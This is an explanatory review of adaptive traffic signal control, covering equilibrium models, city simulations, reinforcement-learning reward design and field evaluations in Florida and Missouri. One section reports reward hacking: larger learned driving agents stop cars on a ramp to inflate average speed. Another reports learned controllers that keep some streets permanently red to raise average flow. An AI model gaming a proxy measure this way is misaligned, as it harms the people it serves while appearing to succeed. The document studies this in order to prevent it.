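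Drivers will use the longer routes only if the shortest route has the longest wait, and therefore a long queue. Max-pressure control responds to that queue by giving the shortest route more green time, until it has all the green. But the shortest route can carry only 2 vehicles a second, so the queues keep growing at any demand between 2 and 2.57. Under P0, traffic at a demand of 2.5 settles with the green divided equally, 1 vehicle a second on the shortest route and half a vehicle a second on each of the others.

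### More than one stable outcome

Liu and Smith tested equal saturation on two identical routes that meet at a signal with a capacity of 30 vehicles a minute. In their model, an even split of traffic is always an equilibrium, but there are also two or four others, depending on demand. In two of these, all the traffic is on one route.

This happens because of how random arrivals affect delay. In their formula, when two approaches are equally saturated, the busier one has the shorter average wait, so a route with two thirds of the traffic has half the signal delay of the other. Driving time has the opposite effect because a busy road is slower to drive along. When demand is low, driving time matters more, and small departures from an even split correct themselves. As demand rises, signal delay comes to matter more, and a small imbalance grows until all the drivers use one route. With the steeper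 of the two driving-time curves that Liu and Smith plotted, the formulas give a changeover at about 23 vehicles a minute.

The result also depends on past demand, an effect called hysteresis. If demand rises above 23 vehicles a minute, traffic shifts onto one route. If it then drops back to 20, the even split is stable again, but traffic stays where it is because the empty route gets almost no green. An engineer who measured the junction at 20 vehicles a minute before and after a busy month could find completely different traffic under the same signal rule. Under P0, with a slightly simpler delay formula, every starting point that Liu and Smith tried led back to the even split.

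However, P0 doesn't always lead to a single outcome. Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues (2025), in *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices*, tested it on a short road that took 30 seconds to drive without delay and a long one that took 60 seconds and had twice the saturation flow. They solved for every equilibrium as demand rose in small steps, using three types of delay formula.

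With Webster's formula, there was only one equilibrium when demand was low, and only one when it was near capacity, where P0 sent everybody to the wide road as intended. At demand levels in between, there were three. In one case, with demand at 97% of the short road's saturation flow, two of the three were stable. Either everyone used the short road, or drivers used both roads and total travel time was higher.

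Which equilibrium occurred depended on whether demand was rising or falling. As demand grew towards a peak, drivers stayed on the short road as long as that equilibrium lasted, then many moved to the long one. As demand fell, the drivers on the long road kept its delay high, and P0 multiplied that delay by a high saturation flow. The long road therefore kept its green time, and drivers kept using it even when it would have been better for all of them to take the short road. Satsukawa and colleagues suggest guiding drivers back to the short road after the peak, or limiting the traffic that enters the area.

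Part of the trouble is that Webster's formula gives a positive delay even on an empty road, because the first car to arrive may meet a red light. P0 therefore gives green to a road that nobody is using. Satsukawa and colleagues also tried a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads that gives an empty road no delay. There was a single equilibrium at every level of demand with the settings common in the United States, but sometimes two stable ones with settings often used in Japan, with nearly everybody on one road or the other. The delay on an empty road therefore isn't the whole explanation.

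### A larger network

Real drivers usually have more than two routes, and most routes pass through several signals. Van Vuren also ran the loop on a model of Weetwood, a suburb of Leeds, with 105 junctions, 17 of them signalled. None of the rules behaved as badly there as with two routes.

At the traffic levels observed in Weetwood, total travel time calculated with Webster's delay formula differed by less than 3% between equal saturation, P0 and a rule that minimised delay for current traffic. P0 was the slowest of the three. With 20% more traffic, equal saturation became erratic, and its total travel time was up to 19% higher than under delay minimisation. P0 stayed within about 3% of delay minimisation.

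Van Vuren then let traffic grow slowly while the signals and drivers kept adjusting. The network ran out of capacity first under equal saturation, at about 1.2 times the observed traffic, and lasted longer under P0 than under delay minimisation. He concluded that this network had no obvious need for a rule that protects capacity, and that delay minimisation generally did best. The two-route failure therefore seems most relevant where a narrow, quick road competes with a wide, slower one and the junction between them is close to full.

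### What a static model leaves out

These models are static, meaning they use a single steady flow for the whole period. When demand exceeds capacity, a static model either has no solution or puts more traffic through the junction than the junction can carry. In a real peak, a queue grows for perhaps an hour and then clears, and some people leave home earlier to avoid it. Real drivers also know less than those in the model, and many don't change their habits to save a few seconds.

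Most of the models also leave out spillback, and this affects P0's main advantage. Smith, Viti and colleagues (2023), in *With spatial queueing, the P0 responsive traffic signal control policy may fail*, give an example in which P0 doesn't achieve the network's full capacity once queues take up road space, even if every street has room for a very long queue. Smith, Iryo and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic control which maximises network throughput*, describe two small networks where, once demand exceeds capacity, more demand leads to fewer completed trips under smooth versions of both P0 and max-pressure control. They propose a simple modification to both rules.

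The total number of trips is also usually fixed, so these models include drivers who move from another road but not people who start driving because the trip got faster. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a simulation of downtown Denver, with 28 signals retimed over 60 simulated days. Each day, drivers chose routes according to congestion, and the number of people driving depended on the delays of previous days. The score gave each completed trip a benefit equal to twice its driving time on empty roads and subtracted the time it actually took. An extra trip therefore raised the score only if its own delay plus the delay it caused other people was less than its driving time on empty roads.

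Jiang and colleagues found that retiming signals every day by Webster's method, which equalises saturation, worked better than the default plan, with no sign of the two-route collapse. But they also found that a powerful optimiser run once, at the start, did better than the same optimiser rerun every 15 days on the latest traffic, which resembles Dickson's result. The repeated runs left three junctions with average delays of more than 35 seconds per vehicle, while the single run left none.

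The best results came from small daily steps. Each day, the program simulated 50 slightly different versions of the current plan with that day's demand, then moved the timing a little in the direction that raised the score. This gave drivers and signals time to adjust to each other. The method still didn't account for how a change in timing would later affect the number of people driving, because the controller had no way to predict this. It therefore searches for a plan that suits the traffic that plan attracts, although a different plan might have attracted different traffic and scored better.

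## Simulations of signals judged locally and across a network

Jiang and colleagues could follow drivers' reactions in Denver for 60 days because they used a computer model of the city. A simulation can count every vehicle on every street, which no road survey does, and researchers can rerun the same morning changing only the signals. But they have to decide how simulated drivers pick routes, how closely they follow the car in front and how many of them set out, and a change in any of these can change the result.

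### Cottbus before and after drivers reroute

In *Effects of user adaption on traffic-responsive signal control in agent-based transport simulations*, Thunig and Nagel (2019) modelled the German city of Cottbus and the surrounding county. Their model has 22 signalled junctions, all in the inner city, and about 33,300 commuters who travel to work in the morning and home in the evening.

The simulator, MATSim, gives each commuter a plan for the day. In each round, it runs the day, scores every plan by how it turned out, and lets some commuters (10% in this study) try a new route. Once the scores stop changing, traffic is roughly in user equilibrium. Streets in MATSim have limited room, so a full street blocks the one behind it.

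Thunig and Nagel first let traffic settle under fixed-time plans, then replaced the plans with one of two responsive controllers. One, Sylvia, starts from the fixed-time plan, cuts every green to 5 seconds, and extends it only while vehicles are approaching, up to one and a half times its planned length. The other, developed by Lämmer and Helbing, has no underlying plan and uses local measurements of approaching vehicles to choose which movements to serve next. Each controller ran for 1,000 rounds. Drivers used their old routes in the first round, and by the last they were using routes they had chosen in response to the new signals.

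In the first round, both controllers cut travel time and delay in the inner city substantially. Drivers then started to use the faster streets. About 1,500 more trips went through the inner city, and nearly all of the time saved there disappeared. The remaining saving was 104 hours of travel time a day under Lämmer's controller and 10 hours under Sylvia.

Across the whole network, however, commuters saved about 650 hours a day, or roughly 35 seconds per trip. Rerouting added delay but increased this saving, because drivers took more direct routes. Total distance driven fell by about 11,000 km, or 170 metres per trip, and the bypass roads became less congested.

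The network as a whole gained, but the area with the new signals kept only about 16% of the hours saved under Lämmer's controller and less than 2% under Sylvia. An engineer who surveyed only the inner city after traffic had settled would have concluded that Sylvia achieved almost nothing. The same survey in the first week would have found a large improvement, which soon disappeared.

In the Cottbus simulation, as in the invented two-route example, drivers moved from a bypass to a shorter road through town. The shift jammed the junction in the invented example, but the centre of Cottbus evidently had room for the extra trips, since total travel time there still fell slightly.

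People who live in the centre may see the result differently, because noise rose there and fell along the bypasses. Thunig and Nagel point out that weighting the noise by the number of people exposed would make the harm look larger, since more people live and work in the centre. Average delay also rose at most inner-city junctions under Lämmer's controller. The noise is a displaced cost that the 650 hours do not include. Thunig and Nagel also compare the signals with a set of bypass roads then under discussion, which would save about 0.3 million hours a year for 35 million euros. The signals would save about 0.2 million for perhaps 3 to 9 million euros, which is much cheaper per hour. Noise complicates this comparison, because the signals draw traffic into the centre and new bypasses would presumably draw it out.

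Thunig and Nagel also varied the capacity of the roads. The saving across the network grew from 430 hours with the least congestion to 1,300 with the most. Fewer drivers switched to the inner city as congestion rose, because a crowded centre is unattractive whatever the signals. In all these runs, commuters could change only their route. If they could also change when they travelled, or switch from bus to car, Thunig and Nagel expect that even more traffic might move to the faster streets. The network's saving might then be smaller, because people who switched from the bus would add cars to the road.

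### Networks too full to control

In *On the impacts of locally adaptive signal control on urban network stability*, Gayah, Gao and Nagle (2014) studied an idealised grid where signals give each approach green time according to how crowded it is. Congestion on such a grid tends to become uneven, with some blocks jammed while others have space. At moderate congestion, the adaptive signals counteracted this, raising average flow and making gridlock less likely. These benefits grew as the signals responded more strongly to traffic.

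On a heavily congested grid, the same signals had little or no effect, because cars can't use a green light when the street ahead is full. Sending drivers around the jammed blocks still helped. More realistic simulations showed the same pattern.

*Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings* (Laval and Zhou, 2020) compares a rule that gives green to the longest queue with one that assigns it at random. The simulated grid has no edges, so a car that drives off one side reappears on the other and the number of cars stays constant. Once the streets held more than about three quarters of the cars that could physically fit, the choice of rule made no difference to average flow. In roughly a third of the grid types tested, random signals did as well as the longest-queue rule at every level of traffic.

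This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which needs some actions to score better than others. Laval and Zhou rewarded a program for the flow through its junction, relative to the flow expected under the longest-queue rule. The program roughly matched that rule when trained in light traffic, but when trained in heavy congestion it usually learned to serve the shortest queue, which is close to the worst policy for ordinary traffic. Laval and Zhou recommend discarding data from congested periods when training.

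Some of the learned controllers did beat the longest-queue rule, on grids with short blocks where few drivers turn. They left some streets permanently green and the streets crossing them permanently red. Average flow across the grid rose because the green streets carried enough cars to make up for the red ones, where nobody moved. Laval and Zhou call this impractical, and no city would accept it. Average flow already covered every street, so evaluating the whole grid would not have revealed the problem without a check on how flow was distributed among the streets.

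It is unclear how often real cities get this full. In Laval and Zhou's simulation, drivers turn at random, trips start and end evenly across the grid, and nobody can leave the jam. In Cottbus, the saving was largest in the most congested runs, but drivers there could use the bypasses. A real rush hour probably falls between the two, with a few districts jammed and traffic moving elsewhere. In that case, gating at the edge of a jammed district may still help.

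### Local and shared rewards

A city usually wants a learning program to shorten trips. But *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025) explains that average travel time makes a poor reward, because it can't be observed when the program has to decide and is hard to attribute to any particular green light.

Designers therefore reward each junction for something they can measure nearby. *CoordLight* (2026) lists queue length, waiting time, speed, stops and pressure among the usual choices, and assumes that better decisions at one junction will spread through the network. The main alternative is a shared reward. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), nine junctions in a square grid all train on the sum of their local rewards.

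A purely local reward can encourage displaced costs, because a junction that empties its queue into a full street leaves the jam in another junction's score. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *CityLight*, give this as their reason for adding a shared term:

*R*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *α* × (the average of *r*ⱼ over the neighbouring junctions)

Here *r*ᵢ is the junction's own reward, which falls as its average queue grows, *r*ⱼ is the same quantity for a neighbour, and *α* is a weight that Zeng and colleagues set to 0.2. For a junction with four neighbours, one more car in a neighbour's queue lowers the reward only a twentieth as much as one more car in its own. If the junction moved a queue of 10 cars to one neighbour, its reward would rise by 10 and fall by 0.5. Later spillback could still reduce that net gain, but the shared term alone does little to discourage the move. Zeng and colleagues tried weights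 of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so their results don't show the effect of a much larger weight.

Researchers tested CityLight on five road networks with between 97 and 13,952 signals. On average, it completed 11.68% more trips than the best competing method. Removing the shared term, which counts neighbours' queues, reduced throughput by 1.28%. Removing any one of the three components that describe neighbouring traffic to each junction reduced it by between 1.66% and 2.23%, so information about neighbouring traffic contributed somewhat more than the shared term did. The original max-pressure rule did very badly in these tests. In Beijing's Chaoyang district, it completed 1,215 trips, compared with 6,076 for fixed-time signals and 5,909 for a version of max-pressure that allowed for road length.

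Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, explain why sharing reward across a whole network often works less well than sharing it among nearby junctions. If a junction's reward leaves out neighbours that its signals affect, the program learns from a biased measure of its own actions. If the reward includes junctions on the other side of the city, it adds noise unrelated to those actions. The best reward covers the neighbourhood that the junction influences. In a test game, Zhao and Li arranged 20 players in a ring, each affecting the four on either side, and the error was smallest when the reward covered about that many. They report that experiments on a large traffic-signal task also supported their analysis.

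This result is about training, and it doesn't justify judging the finished controller only on its own neighbourhood. A controller can learn best from a local reward while its owners evaluate its effects on every street in the city.

How far a junction's influence reaches also depends on traffic. In *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that junctions can learn separately without any loss when there is no spillback, but need to learn jointly when there is. The need for joint learning under spillback fits what else is known about spillback. The claim that separate learning otherwise loses nothing is too strong, because their proof assumes that junctions without spillback have no effect on each other. A platoon released by one signal reaches the next whether or not the street is full, which is why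 engineers use offsets to coordinate signals. They tested their method on only two junctions.

### Mixed results from local rewards

Training signals on local rewards doesn't always move delay elsewhere. Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a real road with seven signals and rewarded the controller at each junction only for reducing delay on that junction's approaches. Travel time along the main road was 2% lower in one direction and 24% lower in the other than under the coordinated, vehicle-actuated timing already in use. Cross-street travel times also fell significantly.

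Two features of the design probably helped. The reward counted vehicles on every approach, so the program couldn't score well by neglecting the side streets. Each junction acted on local information, but the part of the program that evaluated its actions during training used information from all seven. Judging by the 2%, the existing timing was probably already good in the direction engineers had favoured, and most of the available gain was probably elsewhere.

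Braun (2026) reported less consistent results in *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks*. Braun's reward function favours vehicles moving through and leaving a junction's approaches, and penalises braking and queues there. It does not include delay or throughput across the network, and Braun warns that it doesn't guarantee an improvement in either.

One trained program controlled traffic signals in simulations of five German cities. In Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, it completed more trips than every simpler controller, although it had not been trained on Stuttgart. In Mannheim, it did worse than a rule based on queue length, and in Heidelberg it was about level with fixed-time signals. In Freiburg, it completed more trips than fixed-time signals but left more waiting time on the streets, so whether Freiburg gained depends on the measure. The comparison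 is a little unfair to the simpler controllers, which made a decision every 10 seconds while the trained program made one every 5.

Designers sometimes know about a displaced cost but are unable to penalise it. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) adds waiting time to a reward based on queues, so that a few vehicles don't wait indefinitely while busier approaches get the green. The designers dropped this term on the more realistic of their two simulated networks, a model of Monaco whose streets vary a lot in length and capacity, because it made the reward too erratic for stable learning.

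### Rewarding average speed

The best-known example of a traffic controller exploiting its reward involves cars on a motorway rather than signals. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs to drive some of the cars in a simulation of a ramp joining a busy motorway. The real goal was short commutes without harsh acceleration. In one version, they replaced commute time with average speed, which seems like a similar measure.

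Programs with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. As a made-up example, suppose 20 cars average 25 miles an hour when one of them merges. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the other 19 can do 30, and the average for all 20 rises by 14% to 28.5, even though one car never gets onto the highway.

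As the networks grew, commute time jumped at a certain size, when the program found the new strategy, rather than worsening gradually. Pan and colleagues also tried a reward that measured speed only near the merge, and results for commuters again worsened suddenly. They compare this with a city that monitors speeds only on highways, because monitoring every road is too expensive, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. That congestion is a displaced cost in the sense used here, although the city is an illustration they did not simulate.

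Pan and colleagues tested nine imperfect rewards across four simulated tasks, including insulin dosing and pandemic policy. Five of the rewards made the real outcome worse as programs became more capable, four of them abruptly. The other four were harmless. The harmful rewards were hard to identify in advance because most of the imperfect rewards were strongly correlated with the real goal.

Average speed has worked well as a reward for traffic signals, and in one simulation study it led to shorter waits than directly rewarding the program for less waiting. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) compared rewards on a simulated junction in Greater Manchester, keeping the best of ten training runs for each. At about the junction's normal peak, vehicles waited an average of 8.2 seconds when the reward was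 average speed adjusted for demand, 9.0 seconds when it was queue length, and 11.9 seconds when it was stopped time. In heavier traffic, the average wait was 14.3 seconds with the speed reward and 26.3 seconds with the stopped-time reward.

The result probably differs from the ramp because of how many cars the controller would have to stop. The side roads in Manchester are busy, so holding them at red would soon create a long line of stationary cars and lower the average speed. On the ramp, too few cars were stopped to affect the average much. A quiet side street might be more like the ramp.

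Later researchers turned the ramp into a standard test. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when a measure tracks the real goal under ordinary behaviour, but optimising it produces a worse real outcome than ordinary behaviour does. Human drivers almost never park on a ramp permanently, so data from their driving don't show that higher speeds can accompany longer commutes there. Their remedy penalises a program for spending time in situations that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches, and penalises it more when the measure is less closely correlated with the goal. They proved that this gives a lower bound on how much the real outcome improves. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition and adds methods that plan for unfavourable cases.

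The penalty works best against unusual behaviour. It would discourage a signal from staying red all morning, but it would do less to discourage one from making a side street wait 20 seconds longer than before, because drivers experience waits like that every day. Most displaced costs in traffic are of this ordinary kind.

### Where the simulated world stops

A simulation can count every vehicle, but only within the area it models. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a controller for a single simulated junction in Kuwait. It cut average delay by 46% compared with fixed-time signals and 34% compared with vehicle-actuated ones, and the gains held when traffic rose or fell by 15%. Because the model has no second junction, it can't show whether cars leaving the first would increase or reduce delays at neighbouring junctions.

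Simulations also stop at a set time. CityLight's largest test covers nearly all of urban Beijing for one hour of the morning peak, with 143,298 vehicles. By the end of the hour, 70,451 had finished their trips under CityLight and 60,615 under fixed-time signals. The improvement is substantial, but about half of the vehicles were still on the road. A controller can raise the number of completed trips by speeding up short trips and delaying long ones, which would then finish after the count had stopped. Average travel time, which includes the unfinished trips up to that moment, fell by 9%, so there is no sign that this happened on a large scale. Running the simulation until all the vehicles had finished their trips would show whether it happened.

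Simulations often leave out pedestrians. The Manchester junction has a stage that serves only pedestrians, but Cabrejas Egea and colleagues left it out of their simulation to make their results easier to compare with earlier work, and planned to include pedestrians later. Their program therefore never had to stop traffic to let anyone cross, so the waits of 8 or 9 seconds apply only to a junction without pedestrians.

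## Before-and-after studies on real roads

Most field evidence on adaptive signals comes from before-and-after studies. Engineers measure traffic on a road under its old signal timing, install the adaptive system, and measure again months or years later. These studies include real drivers and real detectors, which sometimes fail. But they sample only a few places and hours, and traffic may have changed between the two surveys for reasons unrelated to the signals.

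### Eight roads in Florida

Elefteriadou and colleagues evaluated eight main roads for the Florida Department of Transportation, six with InSync and two with SynchroGreen. The roads were between 1.1 and 9.2 miles long, with 5 to 21 signals each. The researchers collected data on each road for two hours in the morning peak, two in the evening peak and two in between. They drove an instrumented car from end to end at least five times, and started timing only once it had crossed the first junction at normal speed. They also counted traffic and queues at two critical junctions on each road, which they chose with local engineers.

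According to Elefteriadou and colleagues, adaptive signals aim primarily to reduce travel time and stops along main roads, and the systems mostly achieved this. Travel time fell by an average of 9.36%. At the critical junctions, queues of through traffic on the main road shrank by 15.57%, and 6.96% more vehicles got through. On the minor streets, queues grew by 16.98% and throughput fell by only 0.69%.

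The researchers conclude that the systems kept side-street flows the same despite the longer queues. This suggests that the side streets still had enough green time for arriving traffic. But the flow would be the same whether drivers waited 20 seconds or 60, as long as they all got through during the survey. If a queue is 17% longer and the same number of cars pass through it, each driver waits about 17% longer.

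The percentages alone can't show whether the junctions gained overall. Suppose the main-road queue averages 20 cars and the side-street queue 5. The changes would then shorten the main-road queue by 3.1 cars and lengthen the side-street queue by 0.8, a clear gain. If both queues averaged 10 cars, the combined queue would grow slightly. Elefteriadou and colleagues note that large percentage changes often correspond to queues of only a few vehicles.

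### How the eight roads differed

Minor-street queues grew on all eight roads. The queue and flow figures below are for through traffic, and each is the average percentage change across two directions, three periods and two junctions.

| Road | Travel time in each direction | Main-road queue | Minor-street queue | Minor-street flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 17/92, Deland | −11%, −25% | −13% | +34% | +12% |
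| 66th Street, Pinellas County | −11%, −20% | −36% | +26% | −16% |
| 23rd Street, Panama City | −8%, −14% | +4% | +16% | −2% |
| Panama City Beach Parkway | −5%, −12% | −22% | +4% | +2% |
| University Parkway, Sarasota | +11%, −28% | −54% | +20% | +3% |
| SR 70, Manatee County | +6%, −5% | +1% | +4% | 0% |
| Van Fleet Drive and Broadway Avenue, Bartow | −13%, +14% | +11% | +16% | −4% |
| Newberry Road, Gainesville | +23%, 0% | +20% | +37% | −5% |

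On US 17/92, extra traffic caused part of the increase in the minor-street queue, but dividing the change in queue by the change in flow suggests that waits also rose by about 20%. On 66th Street, the queue grew even though fewer cars used the minor streets, so waits there probably rose by about half. Some drivers may have switched to other streets to avoid the wait, but counts at two junctions aren't enough to confirm this.

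Panama City Beach Parkway came closest to a gain that left no one worse off. Its main-road queues fell by more than a fifth, while minor-street queues grew by only 3.5%. It has about one signal per mile, the fewest of the eight roads. However, its changes in travel time were not statistically significant.

Where SR 70 crosses US 301, a busy road with adaptive signals of its own, the system favoured US 301. Travel time on US 301 fell by 20% and its queues by 24%. An evaluation that covers only SR 70 leaves out this benefit and makes SR 70 look like a failure. The researchers found the benefit only because they went back and measured the cross street.

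On Newberry Road, traffic got worse on both the main road and the minor streets, so the system did not help one group of drivers by making things worse for another. In the evening peak, a trip in one direction went from taking 2.6 times as long as on an empty road to taking 3.7 times as long. The road has 12 signals in 1.45 miles, and Elefteriadou and colleagues report that this close spacing interfered with vehicle detection. The system ran on and off from November 2014 until June 2015, when the operators went back to the previous coordinated timing.

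The researchers left Newberry Road out of their averages because the system there wasn't working as expected. This is reasonable for judging a system that works, but a city deciding whether to buy one also needs to know how often it fails. With Newberry Road included, main-road queues fell by 11.1% on average and minor-street queues grew by 19.5%. Travel times fell by about 6% with Newberry Road and 9% without it, based on a simple average of the travel times in the table.

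University Parkway also has a large effect on the averages. Workers were rebuilding a motorway interchange there during the second survey, and the main road carried about 10% less traffic. The researchers excluded the junctions affected by the work, but if the whole road were left out, the average fall in main-road queues would be 9%. The rise in minor-street queues would still be about 17%, so the evidence of longer minor-street queues depends less on any one road than the evidence of shorter main-road queues does.

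Elefteriadou and colleagues also fitted a formula for the change in travel time:

change = −0.455 + 0.046 × (signals per mile) + 0.479 × (previous speed ÷ speed limit)

If traffic previously moved at 60% of the speed limit, the formula predicts an 8% fall in travel time with two signals per mile and a 1% rise with four. It explains only about 31% of the variation, and the data come from eight roads. The researchers recommend adaptive signals for roads with widely spaced junctions, quiet side streets, and heavy traffic that is still within capacity. Extra waiting would also affect fewer people on quiet side streets than on busy ones.

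### Crashes and the benefit-cost ratio

The researchers compared monthly crashes before and after installation on six of the roads, using records from January 2013 to November 2017. With side streets included, crashes fell by 23% on 23rd Street, 18% on US 17/92 and 7% in Bartow. They rose by 6% on University Parkway and 8% on 66th Street, and more than doubled on Panama City Beach Parkway. Crashes also rose in the surrounding counties, so the three decreases went against the local trend. The increase on University Parkway was smaller than the 14% increase in its county.

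These results also depend on which roads are counted. In Bartow, crashes on the main road alone rose by 32%, but the total including side streets fell. Elefteriadou and colleagues consider the total more appropriate there because the route is L-shaped. They suggest that growing tourism may explain the increase at Panama City Beach, and a change in crash reporting is another possibility.

Some of the counts can't be right. For University Parkway after installation, the report lists 322 crashes on the main road alone but only 313 on the main road and side streets together. Elefteriadou and colleagues conclude that crashes could fall by up to 18% where signals are reasonably close together and nothing such as construction interferes. This conclusion fits US 17/92 well but is too favourable a forecast for a typical road.

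The benefit-cost ratio divides the money value of savings in travel time, fuel, emissions and crashes by the cost of the systems. The overall ratio was 12.8 with crashes included and 5.4 without them, so more than half of the higher figure comes from crash savings. The researchers warn that a single death could turn the safety benefit from negative to positive.

They attribute the benefits mainly to shorter travel times along the main roads. Their summary of the calculation doesn't mention delay on minor streets, so neither ratio shows that main-road drivers gained more time than side-street drivers lost. With a ratio of 5.4, the investment could absorb a substantial extra cost and still pay for itself, but the cost of side-street delay depends on traffic volumes as well as queues.

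### Route 291 in Missouri

In *Evaluation of an Adaptive Traffic Signal System*, Hutton, Bokenkroger and Meyer (2010) measured side-street delay in seconds per vehicle, which is easier to weigh against main-road savings. They studied a 2.5-mile stretch of Route 291 in Lee's Summit, Missouri, where the state installed InSync at 12 signals in March 2009. They surveyed the road before installation, in November 2008, then about a month after installation and again in September 2009. In each survey, they made at least ten test drives in each direction during each of five periods of the day.

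Southbound travel time between the morning peak and noon fell the most, from 370 seconds to 226. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) lists the project in a database of transport benefits, with a headline saying travel time improved by up to 39%. That was the best of ten results. Across both directions and all five periods, travel time fell by about 21% on average. Northbound travel time did not change significantly in the morning peak or the period after it.

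Observers measured delay on the minor streets by counting the queue every 16 seconds for 20 minutes. They did this on both side-street approaches at four junctions, in three periods of the day. Between the first survey and the average of the later two, delay rose in 19 of 24 comparisons. The changes ranged from a fall of 20 seconds to a rise of 18, and most were between −3 and +12 seconds. Each survey produced only one average per approach and period, so Hutton and colleagues could not test whether the changes were statistically significant.

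Side-street delay generally rose most at the places and times where main-road delay fell most. At Langsford Road in the evening peak, westbound drivers' average delay rose from 23 seconds to 41, while southbound drivers on Route 291 saved 45 seconds there, the largest saving on the road, and northbound drivers saved 19. At Columbus Street, both side-street approaches got slower only in the period when main-road delay fell significantly.

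This wasn't true everywhere. Between the morning peak and noon, main-road drivers at Langsford Road saved 7 seconds in one direction and 17 in the other, while side-street drivers lost about 1 second. The old timing had probably wasted green time there, or released main-road traffic at the wrong moment to reach the next green light.

### Weighing a small loss against a larger gain

Hutton and colleagues conclude that the main road's gains more than offset the side streets' losses. A large saving for many drivers can justify a small delay for a few, as in the second row of the invented example at the start. The study's counts allow a rough test of the conclusion at two of the four junctions.

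Each estimate below is the change in delay multiplied by the average of the vehicle counts before and after installation. The main-road counters recorded axles, so the estimates assume two per vehicle. They also assume that every main-road driver, including those who turned, had the same change in delay as the test car.

| Junction and period | Main-road time saved per hour | Side-street time lost per hour |
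|---|---|---|
| Langsford Road, morning peak | 0.3 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Langsford Road, after the morning peak | 4.7 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Langsford Road, evening peak | 18.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Tudor Road, morning peak | 1.9 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Tudor Road, after the morning peak | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Tudor Road, evening peak | 8.5 hours | 0.7 hours |

These figures support Hutton and colleagues' conclusion overall. Even at Langsford Road in the evening, where side-street drivers lost the most time, main-road drivers saved six times as much. Across all six rows, main-road drivers saved about 38 hours and side-street drivers lost about 7.

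It is unclear whether drivers at Tudor Road gained or lost time overall in the morning peak. The side street carried roughly 740 vehicles an hour, nearly half as many as the main road, and northbound main-road drivers also lost about 4 seconds each. Using the traffic counts from before installation, drivers at the junction gain a combined total of about an hour for every hour of traffic, but using the later counts, they lose about half an hour.

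Longer delays nearby also offset part of the saving at Tudor Road. Southbound traffic passes Mulberry Street just before Tudor Road, and in the evening peak, average southbound delay on the first part of the road beyond Mulberry Street rose by 17 seconds. At the traffic levels used in the table, drivers lost about 6 hours there, compared with the 8.5 hours saved at Tudor Road. Southbound trips along the whole road still got 74 seconds faster because drivers saved time further on.

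Mulberry Street is also the first signal for southbound traffic, and Hutton and colleagues explain that it holds vehicles back to form platoons. They start timing in the middle of that junction, so their measurements leave out the wait at the red light. They argue that the chance of meeting a red there depends on how much green time the main road gets, rather than on how well the system coordinates traffic. But the adaptive system also controls that green time, so a change in the wait there is part of its effect.

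Hutton and colleagues also found no relationship between traffic on a side street and the change in its delay, so the losses were not limited to quiet streets. They leave the state's engineers to decide how to divide delay between the roads, and expect the decision to depend partly on what local drivers will accept. A westbound commuter who waits 18 seconds longer at Langsford Road every evening recovers some of that time only if the rest of the trip uses Route 291.

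Other evaluations show a similar range of results. Virginia's transportation department studied InSync on 13 roads between 2011 and 2015, according to Elefteriadou and colleagues. Side-street delay commonly rose by 5 to 10 seconds, but total delay usually fell. In Atlanta, according to FHWA, the ACS Lite system substantially reduced both main-road travel time and side-street queues at peak hours. FHWA also lists a 1999 study in Omaha in which travel time, delay and stops all increased.

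Adaptive signals can also delay drivers on the main road. Hutton and colleagues cite a 2005 evaluation in Vancouver, Washington, of an adaptive system on a road with 12 signals. Delay fell by 31% to 44% in one direction and rose by 17% to 73% in the other. An evaluation that reported only the better direction would have hidden the added delay in the other.

### What evaluations leave out

Many of the studies in FHWA's 2013 review relied on end-to-end travel times and a few side-street counts, and were less thorough than the Florida and Missouri studies. Someone who drives two blocks on the main road and then waits to turn left could lose time on every trip without affecting those measurements.

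Neither the Florida nor the Missouri study measured how long pedestrians waited. On Route 291, pressing the button to cross interrupted InSync's band of green, but Hutton and colleagues did not measure how many people were crossing, so they couldn't tell how pedestrians and the system affected each other.

Some of these gaps make adaptive signals look worse than they are. FHWA notes that evaluators with small budgets often study only peak hours, although adaptive signals may help more at other times, when traffic varies more. In Florida, staff told Elefteriadou and colleagues that the systems were effective outside peak hours at all sites but during peak hours at only some. A few test drives also can't show whether travel times have become more predictable, and drivers may value predictability as much as a shorter average trip.

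FHWA also warns that equal percentages can hide very different savings. Cutting stops from 1 to 0.5 on a short road and from 14 to 7 on a long one are both 50% reductions, but the second saves drivers 14 times as many stops. Most agencies set no target in advance, which makes it easy to choose a favourable measure later. One exception was Menlo Park, California, whose targets included a 5% reduction in side-street delay. The system met them outside peak hours and largely met lower targets in the evening peak.

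Many evaluations then calculate a benefit-cost ratio by assuming that the measured saving will last for the life of the system. FHWA considers this unrealistic because most agencies would have retimed the old signals anyway, every three to five years or after repeated complaints. The fair comparison is with an old system that also gets some maintenance.

### Traffic growth, season and old timing

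Traffic can change for many reasons in the months between surveys. If it falls, queues shrink under any signal timing, so the new system looks more effective than it is. Growth in traffic can hide a real improvement. FHWA describes a Minnesota evaluation whose original and final surveys were three years apart. When the evaluators adjusted for changes in traffic, they found substantially more road sections that had improved.

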